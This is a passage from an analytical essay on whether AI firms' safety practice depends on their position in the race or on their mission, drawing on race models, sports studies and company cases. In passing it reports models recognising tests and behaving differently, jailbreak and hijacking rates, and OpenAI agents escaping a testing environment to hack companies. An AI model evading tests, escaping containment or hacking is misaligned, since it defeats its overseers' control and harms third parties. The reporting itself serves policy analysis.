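If d is 10%, the laggard needs at least a 23% chance of winning before it will take the risk when enmity is 0.3, but only a 7% chance when enmity is 0.6. A laggard that is very far behind has almost no chance of winning, so it holds back even when enmity is fairly high, while one that is closer may take the risk.

Stafford and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the full model. When enmity is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

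In the high-enmity case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up. The chance of a disaster depends on how well a state understands what it deploys, and a state that has caught up can get the same performance from technology it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, the laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best technology. After catching up, it can deploy equally capable technology with a 1% chance of disaster.

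This is the best theoretical support for the view that followers are the dangerous ones, but it depends on high enmity, where each side sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a shared disaster. Stafford and colleagues, whose paper is a preliminary draft, had rival great powers in mind. States may see a rival's victory that way, but most firms probably don't, since the second-best AI developer can still make money. With moderate enmity, the model predicts the opposite, that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear laggard. A firm close to bankruptcy, or one whose founders think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, might still behave like the desperate laggard.

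### Weightlifters who are behind

Weightlifting is a good place to look for this behaviour because lifters have to announce how much they will attempt, which lets researchers separate the risk a lifter takes from how well the lift goes. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used data on 3,763 athletes from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each of the 41,550 observations covers one athlete at one stage of a competition.

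Each athlete has six attempts, and the ranking changes a lot between them, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks in the same competition. An athlete's lasting character therefore can't explain the differences they found. The ideal study of AI firms would compare the same firm at different places in the race, so that its founding mission couldn't explain any differences in its safety practice.

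Weightlifters took more risk the further behind they were, but only down to sixth place. The extra weight they announced was at least 1.8 kg more in sixth place than in first, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth it shrank, and somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place athletes announced no more than they did when leading. In one set of estimates, the largest steps between neighbouring places were from first to second (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth, the first place outside the medals (0.24 kg).

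This fits Liu's follower, who takes risks while the prize is within reach, better than it fits the simple rule that people get more reckless the further behind they are. It doesn't mean that the AI developer in sixth place should be the most dangerous, because dozens of lifters may compete for three medals, while there are only about eight frontier developers.

Distance mattered as well as rank. Genakos and Pagliero compared athletes with those who had rivals close on both sides:

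- Athletes with a rival close ahead and nobody close behind announced 1.2 kg more.
- Athletes with a rival close behind and nobody close ahead announced 1.2 kg less.

The second result is the opposite of what happened in NASCAR, where drivers crashed more when rivals threatened them from behind. The results probably differ because a lifter protects a place with a safe lift, while a driver has to keep going fast. An AI developer under threat has to release something better soon, so it is probably more like the driver. If so, the weightlifting study is better evidence about how followers behave than how leaders do.

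The effect was also modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg made failure about two points more likely. And the pattern doesn't appear in every sport or contest. In a natural experiment with professional teams, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts from those who are behind.

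### The followers' defence

A follower can argue that it doesn't need to be as careful as the leader. If stronger models are already available, a weaker one gives people few dangerous abilities that they couldn't get elsewhere. By this argument, the leader should test thoroughly because its models may do things no earlier model could, which is less likely with the follower's.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that may cause a disaster, and assumes that the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. This defence of followers needs that assumption, though the paper didn't set out to defend them. For example, a disaster might happen when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. If the leader has reached level 100 safely, the threshold must be higher than that, so a follower at level 90 adds no risk.

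But the firms in that model can decide only when to stop, not how carefully to build the technology, so we can't use the model to judge whether a careless follower is dangerous. Stafford and colleagues let the risk depend on how well a developer understands its own system, and in their model a laggard with weaker technology can be more dangerous than the leader.

Which assumption is better depends on the kind of harm. The defence is most convincing for dangers that appear only at a new level of capability, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. It doesn't work for ordinary accidents, because a better model elsewhere doesn't help users who get harmful medical advice from a follower's model.

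Deliberate misuse lies in between. A criminal can't use the best model if its developer has withheld it or its safeguards block the request, so a new release should be compared with the strongest model that would help the criminal. Suppose the leader's model scores 162 and refuses, and the best model that doesn't refuse scores 145. A follower that releases an unguarded model scoring 155 is 7 points behind the leader, but it has given criminals a model 10 points stronger than any they could use before. If it also publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model later.

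A follower could make the better argument that it can learn from the leader's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may delay entering a market to benefit from rivals' experimentation. A follower that actually waits could be safer than the leader while doing less testing of its own. Waiting helps most when firms' models are similar and fail in the same ways, but Choi and colleagues also found that similar technology makes a race to the bottom more likely.

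Borrowing the leader's safety methods can backfire too. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, a laggard can hold back when deploying its best technology carries an 18% risk of disaster, but it deploys at once when the risk is 16%. A small improvement in safety can therefore increase the total danger, because a developer that was holding back now deploys. A large enough improvement still reduces the danger.

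### A follower that catches up quickly

Even where the defence is right, it holds only while the firm is behind, which may not be long. Anthropic was fifth in September 2025 and could have argued then that its models added little risk, but nine months later it was in the lead. Meta narrowed its gap with the leader from 17 points to 7.3 in the year to September 2026. At that rate, it would catch up in about nine more months.

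Progress can also come in jumps. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points between the start of September and 9 November 2026, though revisions to the index may account for a few of them. A similar jump from Meta's 155.2 would have produced a model stronger than any on the market in September.

A developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. Suppose a firm that is behind has prepared only the light precautions that suit a weak model, and needs three months to build stronger ones. If the new model turns out to be the best in the world, the firm has to hold it back for three months or release it without the right protection. It faces this choice just when it has a chance to take the lead, which is when it has the most to lose by waiting.

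If the leader pauses out of caution for longer than its lead, the follower can overtake it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk remains if only one firm stops. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each also prefers to keep developing until it is sure the other has, so the technology advances further.

A follower could avoid most of this by preparing for the strongest model it might plausibly train next, rather than the weaker one it sells now. But it would then have to pay for the precautions a leader takes before it earned as much as a leader does.

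## The view that mission predicts practice whatever the position

A firm's mission influences whom it hires, which investors it accepts and what its staff would resign over, and these change more slowly than its place in the race. A firm with a safety mission should therefore stay more careful than its rivals even when it falls behind.

Late starters are the best test of this view. They all began behind, so if position explained everything, they should have behaved alike at the same stage. The race model gives another reason to look at them, because in it a safety mission does more good in a follower than in a leader. Three of the firms below were new, and Meta fell so far behind that it started again.

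| Firm | Position at the time | What it did | Date | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A year old, with a strong private model and no product | Held back its first Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Its chief executive says he feared starting a race |
| Safe Superintelligence | New, with no public model | Promised to sell nothing before a safe superintelligence | June 2024 | Its founders wanted to avoid commercial pressure |
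| xAI | Two years old and close to the front | Released Grok 4 without a system card | July 2025 | Its owner promoted the model's benchmark scores |
| Meta | Last of eight in September 2025, then catching up | Published long safety reports on its Muse models | From April 2026 | It said stronger models needed stronger protections |

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's founders had a view about safety before the company had a product. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the group left OpenAI with a shared belief that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that this would not be enough, he said, because computing power doesn't give a model its values.

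Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company had about 50 staff in the summer of 2022 and had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but Anthropic kept it private. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic released Claude 1 in March 2023.

Amodei gave his reasons for holding Claude back on a podcast, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) and at greater length on NDTV. He feared that a launch would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. A couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, but none had acted. ChatGPT's launch started the race, so keeping Claude private could no longer prevent it. He thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. It can't have gained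 more than about six, the time from the start of summer 2022 to ChatGPT's launch.

He also called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said it probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. A start-up with no customers has a strong incentive to launch early, so if his account is right, this is a strong example of mission overriding commercial interest.

Anthropic's decision to wait is weaker evidence that mission predicts practice whatever the position. By Amodei's description, Anthropic was at or near the front in capability, and nobody else was selling anything comparable. The view that a lead makes caution easier would predict the same choice. Anthropic also stopped waiting after a rival launched. Amodei can fairly answer that his aim stayed the same and that waiting no longer served it. But then predicting what Anthropic will do requires knowing what its rivals have done as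 well as its aim.

The account is also Amodei's own, given more than three years later, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to his firm. His reasons are harder to check than the order of the releases. A firm of 50 people might have waited partly because it couldn't serve millions of users. What the firm gave up by waiting was also clearer afterwards, since few people in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to spread as fast as ChatGPT did.

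As another sign of sincerity, Amodei notes that Anthropic has argued for chip policies that made its own suppliers very angry. Angering them hurts Anthropic, but limits on chip exports also slow down its Chinese competitors, so even this doesn't show whether Anthropic is acting on principle or out of self-interest.

### Grok 4 and Claude 4

Anthropic and xAI are the most useful pair to compare because they were close together in the race in mid-2025. In Epoch's ranking for September 2025, xAI was second and Anthropic fifth, but they were only about nine weeks of progress apart, and the scores are uncertain enough that the two firms may have been level.

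Anthropic and xAI differed greatly in their safety practice. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models in May with a system card. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, notes that these models were also the first to need Level 3 protection, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety framework. xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) describes a launch largely about benchmark results. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) points out that there was no system card, although Musk, xAI's founder, had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

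If being ahead makes firms more careful, or being behind makes them less careful, xAI should have been slightly more careful than Anthropic. It was less careful, so something other than rank affected their safety practice.

Futurism collected public objections from safety researchers at other AI developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI joked that even DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes needs a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. He accepted that Google and OpenAI had been slow to publish some system cards, but said they had at least done the testing. Both men worked for competitors, but they were right about the missing card, which Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, had also noticed.

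Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the firm had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI then published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had failed to publish its results promptly, which is less serious than skipping the tests. But during those six weeks, the public had no results to check his claim against.

Events just before Grok 4's launch give the mission view some support, because they show that a firm's purpose can shape its practice, including for the worse. In late June, Musk complained that Grok was too "woke" and promised to retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted racist and pro-Nazi messages. xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, including one that told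 the model it wasn't afraid to offend people. On either explanation, xAI had deliberately made Grok more willing to offend, and nothing about its place in the race required that.

The episode also suggests that a founder's fear of AI is different from a safety mission. Musk had warned about AI for years, but xAI's stated purpose was to understand the universe, and the company did not publish a system card on time.

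Customers are the main rival explanation for the difference between the two firms. Anthropic was selling largely to businesses, and Fortune described Claude as the model they seemed to like best, with annual revenue heading for almost $10 billion. A bank or a hospital may want to see test results before it buys. Grok reached much of its public through Musk's social network, X, whose users mostly don't ask for system cards. Anthropic's mission may have helped it win those business customers, in which case the mission would have shaped its safety practice partly through them. But a firm with no mission might publish the same documents to satisfy the same buyers.

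### A firm that stayed out of the market

Ilya Sutskever, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders in June 2024. The company's website, Safe Superintelligence Inc., says the company has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and promises that product cycles will not distract it. Global Village Space quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Sutskever said the firm would do nothing else until it had built one.

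This answers the argument that followers have to cut corners, because a firm with no customers can't lose any while it tests. It needs patient investors instead, and Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders had not made clear how they would cover their costs or earn a return.

Meta later tried to buy the company and failed. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in July 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive, according to i-SCOOP. Refusing a buyer as large as Meta is better evidence of the company's purpose than anything on its website, although an owner who expected a higher price later would also refuse. Gross's departure shows that competitors could still hire the company's people even though it stayed out of the market.

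Safe Superintelligence is good evidence that a founding purpose can decide whether a firm sells products at all, but it reveals little about how a firm behaves under pressure, because it arranged to avoid that pressure. It has no score on Epoch's index, so its position can't be judged from there, and it has no release, so there is no testing window to measure. It may still be racing in research, since it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

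Anthropic had a similar mission, and its founders had also left OpenAI with safety in mind. But they made the opposite decision about the market and chose to sell a chatbot within months of ChatGPT's launch.

### Meta's safety reports

Meta is the hardest case for this view. Its AI lab was founded to do open research, and its current aim, according to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Neither is a safety mission. Meta was also more than a year behind the leader in September 2025.

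By then Meta had begun to rebuild its AI work from the ground up, starting in August 2025 according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Muse Spark, the first result, came out on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that work on the underlying technology took nine months. On the day of the release, Meta also announced a stricter safety framework with a new section on loss of control, and promised a detailed safety report for its most advanced models, though a developer hurrying to catch up might have published very little.

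Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's launch. Before adding safeguards, Meta's testers could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so they classed it as "high risk". With safeguards, they rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". In one test, the model with safeguards refused 98% of dangerous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

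Meta also published unflattering results. Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests in a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, about three times the rate for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Meta looked for this and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

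Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed in July. The new version was much better at hacking, solving 92.9% of the exercises in one test compared with 65.4% before, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in that area either. It was also much harder to misuse. These are some of Meta's results, in percentages, where lower is better:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
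|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hidden instructions that hijacked the model | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful actions in tests of a misaligned agent | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta ran these comparisons itself and chose which tests to include. Even so, Meta, which has no safety mission, roughly matched Anthropic on those tests within three months, while it was still trying to catch up in capability.

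Meta's October releases came with less complete safety documentation. Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October with a model card and a promise of a full safety report "soon" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Three days later, it did the same with Muse Spark Open, a model whose weights anyone can download (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

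A late report matters more when the weights are released, because Meta can't recall them if outsiders find a problem. The April report also left out attacks in which someone retrains the model for harmful purposes, because users had no access to the weights. Anyone who downloads the open version can retrain it. Meta did give that version extra safety training, and said it met the framework's thresholds for release.

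Meta withheld the weights of Muse Wonder, its best model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta's laboratory began with open research, so its founding purpose did not predict its practice very well.

### Why Meta became more thorough

A mission that stays the same can't explain why practice changed, so the cause must be something else that did change. Meta's explanation, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is that protections have to keep pace with more capable models. That reason depends on the model's capability, not its rank among competitors. Muse Spark would have reached the same "high risk" category even if every rival had been a year further ahead.

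Outside obligations probably also contributed. In an earlier framework, Meta linked its rules to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in May 2024. European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after Grok 4's launch and before any Muse model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) explains that these rules also treat open and closed models differently, so the choice about Muse Wonder's weights affected what Meta had to file.

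Meta also has a commercial reason for its safety work. Its Muse agent is meant to act for people, who won't give it their messages and calendars if they distrust it. The stated aim of *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long technical account by a Meta vice-president, is to show users how far they can trust the agent.

Defenders of this view can reasonably reply that a developer's mission may also affect its rivals' practice. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and other developers then wrote their own. If rivals copy a careful firm's standard, comparing the firm with them will understate the effect of its mission, just as a drug trial understates a drug's effect when patients in the untreated group get hold of it. Such copying could explain why Meta in 2026 looked more like Anthropic than xAI did in 2025. But the reply also makes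 the view harder to test, because both large and small differences between firms would then count in its favour.

### The counterexample of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders also worried about safety, but critics have since accused the company of rushing releases to beat its rivals. Musk sued it in February 2024, alleging that it had put profit ahead of the public good, but dropped the suit in June. He had founded a competitor the year before, so his complaint deserves some suspicion, but he was far from the only critic.

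One reply is that OpenAI's mission changed. Some of the people who cared most about safety left to start Anthropic in 2021, Sutskever left in 2024, and the safety team he led no longer exists. If a company's mission is what its people believe in, the 2015 announcement is a poor guide to OpenAI's mission today.

This is plausible, but it greatly weakens the mission view. If a firm's mission can change, the race may be what changes it, for example when a successful product brings in investors who expect the next one on time. In that case, the firm's position is the underlying cause and the lost mission is only an intermediate step. The argument can also become circular. If we treat rushing out a model as proof that a firm has lost its mission, then no careless firm can count as having one. The evidence that the mission changed has to come from something else, such as who left and what they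 were working on.

The other reply is that OpenAI's mission was never comparable. Its declared mission was to benefit humanity, and someone could sincerely believe that the best way to do that is to give people useful AI quickly, so a fast release would be consistent with it.

If we take the view to predict that firms with a safety mission are careful and other firms are not, it is right about Anthropic and xAI and wrong about Meta. Coin tosses would get at least two out of three right half the time. Counting Safe Superintelligence as a success makes the score three out of four, which coin tosses would match or beat 31% of the time. Also counting OpenAI as a failure makes it three out of five, which coin tosses would match or beat 50% of the time.

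Leaving OpenAI out avoids the failure, but it makes Anthropic the only firm in the comparison with both a safety mission and a product. Any effect of its business customers, its wealth or Amodei's temperament will then look like an effect of the mission.

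## The view that mission and position work together

On this view, how much safety a firm wants depends on its mission, and how much it must give up to get that safety depends on its position in the race. Firms do less of something when they have to give up more for it, so even a sincere firm will be less careful under pressure than it would like to be.

A small calculation shows how the two might combine. Suppose the first week of testing finds the most problems and each later week finds fewer, so that week number n is worth m/n to the firm. Here m measures how much the firm cares about safety. Each week also costs p in lost business. The firm stops when another week isn't worth its price, which happens after m/p weeks. Let m be 8 for a firm with a safety mission and 4 for other firms, and let p be 1 for a leader and 2 for a follower:

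| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with a safety mission | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Other firm | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

The mission adds four weeks to a leader's testing but only two to a follower's. Someone who compared a follower that has the mission with a leader that doesn't would find four weeks of testing at both, and might wrongly conclude that neither mission nor position matters.

The race model gives the opposite result, with a safety mission helping when the firm that has it is behind. It would therefore help to know whether safety-minded firms stand out more for their safety practices when they are ahead or behind.

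The best evidence that mission and position work together comes from the developers' own rules, several of which make caution depend on rivals.

### Two clauses from OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it, because it worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. The promise would typically apply when a rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

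OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Its mission therefore gave it reasons both to race and to stop.

OpenAI's promise to step aside was easy to keep while no other developer was ahead. In 2023, after ChatGPT had put it in the lead, OpenAI still listed this promise among the ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But its new principles of April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to the news site index.vn. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a shift in focus since the Charter towards the economic benefits of AI.

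OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause. Anthropic, probably the rival that best fits the Charter's description, took the lead two months after the new principles came out. The timing is consistent with a firm keeping a promise only until doing so would put it at a disadvantage, but OpenAI may have outgrown a document it wrote as a small nonprofit.

The other clause is in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) opens with the firm's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In announcing this version in April 2025, OpenAI explained that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to meet four conditions:

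- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The reasoning resembles the followers' defence. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

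OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and it apparently hasn't announced any. In 2026 it moved towards stricter rules instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

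The old framework still applied in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the firm's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which meant stronger safeguards. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the firm was still working on a framework for its new practices.

OpenAI took on a large new burden while trailing in second place on Epoch's index. Its position had recently got worse and its declared mission had not become more cautious, so neither explains the change well. An accident and a more dangerous model explain it better. The view that mission and position work together also has to allow for such causes.

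### Anthropic's promises about rivals

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, of September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

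Even then, the promise was conditional, because Anthropic had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that what it commits to depends partly on what its rivals do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of things the company plans to do whatever others do, and a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. For AI that can automate research, for example, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research projects on security, which the company can finish without reaching that level of protection.

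The policy also has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has three:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
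| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay its own highly capable models as needed until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise about leading applies only while it has the lead. If it were four months ahead and needed six months to make its argument, it would have to wait about four months and could then continue without the argument. This is close to Bostrom's idea of using a lead for safety work, but written into company policy. The policy does not define a "significant" lead in months.

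Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" here only if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July, a month after taking the lead, Anthropic clarified that the second test concerns the actual pace of progress. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, it would not treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue, but the change also makes the two promises to delay less likely to apply.

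Neither promise requires Anthropic to delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. The race model predicts the most danger in this situation. It could easily occur, because the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Since April, Anthropic has added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

Anthropic itself assesses its rivals and its lead over them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a risk assessment. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other firms' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the decision.

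Anthropic has apparently not invoked its promise about leading, and the conditions for it have probably never been met. Its clearest recent lead lasted eight days. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, so he presumably didn't think it had arrived. The training delay reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) therefore seems to go beyond what the company had promised, which counts in favour of the mission explanation.

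### Why the promise changed

Semafor describes the February revision as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A change of rank doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it made the promise in 2023, and it wasn't leading when it withdrew it. This counts against the view that competition wore down the mission.

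A better explanation is that the promise became harder to keep. In 2023 it was easy to keep because models were far from the capabilities that would have required a pause. By 2026 they were much closer, and keeping the promise might have meant stopping while others carried on. In the calculation above, p rose at least as much because of the model's capability as because of the firm's position. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed the rule before any rival had forced it to.

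Other developers have made similar arguments. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed might not count. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

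According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans a further policy framework on how fast AI development should go, alongside its rules for individual models.

### The case for conditional promises

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a careful firm that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful firm could no longer do safety research on the best models. In a statement that Quartz (2026) quotes, the company warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

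In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI has also argued that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

A conditional promise can excuse the firm that makes it, and it can also change what the rival wants to do. In the earlier example of a close race, each firm gets 6 if both are careful, but a firm that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 8, so both cut corners and get 2 each. Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

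Suppose each firm promises to be careful exactly as long as the other is. A firm that cuts corners can no longer expect 8, because its rival will soon do the same and each will get 2. Each gets 6 if both are careful, so both should stay careful. An unconditional promise gives the rival no reason to be careful, since it can cut corners and still get 8.

This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and respond before the cheater benefits. Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies.

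Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, and Anthropic's choice of which to take alone fits this reasoning. The first step, which Anthropic committed to on its own, is to give outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Admitting evaluators probably reduces Anthropic's lead much less than slowing down would, so it took that step alone and made the rest depend on other parties. But the first step also makes the other two possible, because firms can't rely on an agreement that nobody can check.

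Even people who want a much longer slowdown make it depend on rivals. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks Anthropic doesn't go far enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, but if China then seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. So a firm that makes its slowdown depend on rivals isn't necessarily insincere.

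### When firms judge their own rivals

But every firm can call its rivals less careful. It knows its own precautions in detail, sees little of anyone else's, and benefits from finding a reason to relax its own.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would prevent a downward spiral if firms judged each other accurately. Suppose firm A's safeguards rate 80 out of 100, firm B's rate 60, and both firms follow this rule. A can lower its safeguards to 61 but no further, and B can't lower its safeguards at all because it would have to stay above A.

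But if each firm underrates the other by 10 points, A sees B's 60 as 50 and goes down to 51. B sees that as 41 and goes down to 42, and A then goes down to 33. Each firm believes throughout that it is the more careful one. OpenAI's other conditions would slow this down, especially the public announcement, which would give outsiders a chance to object.

Anthropic's promise about leading has the opposite weakness. It applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so managers who want to release a model have an incentive to believe that rivals are close. That belief is hard to disprove because rivals' unreleased models are secret. It may also often be right, since recent leads have been short.

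Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, was winning. If everyone slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. A leader's call for restraint could therefore reflect its mission, its commercial interest or both, and the same call would be more convincing from a firm that was losing.

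A mission can also make a firm compete harder. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can lead others to adopt better practices, partly because good staff prefer to work for it. He believes this works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

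Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is thereby drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set a good example from second place. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests.

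This complicates the idea that a firm's mission sets its goal while its position determines how much it loses by delaying. If a firm believes that it must lead in order to do good, its mission makes each week of delay seem like a greater loss. In the first table, suppose a safety-minded follower counts each week of delay as a loss of 4 instead of 2, because it thinks its influence on the industry is at stake. It then tests for 8 ÷ 4 = 2 weeks, no longer than a follower with no safety mission.

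### Scientists in a hurry

Structural biology offers a test of whether people's aims soften the effect of competition. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes first gets much of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied their work using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. Clancy's newsletter on innovation research explains that the data measure each project's effort and quality unusually well.

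In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to work on a structure before publishing. More time improves the work but also gives a competitor more time to publish first. The structures with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

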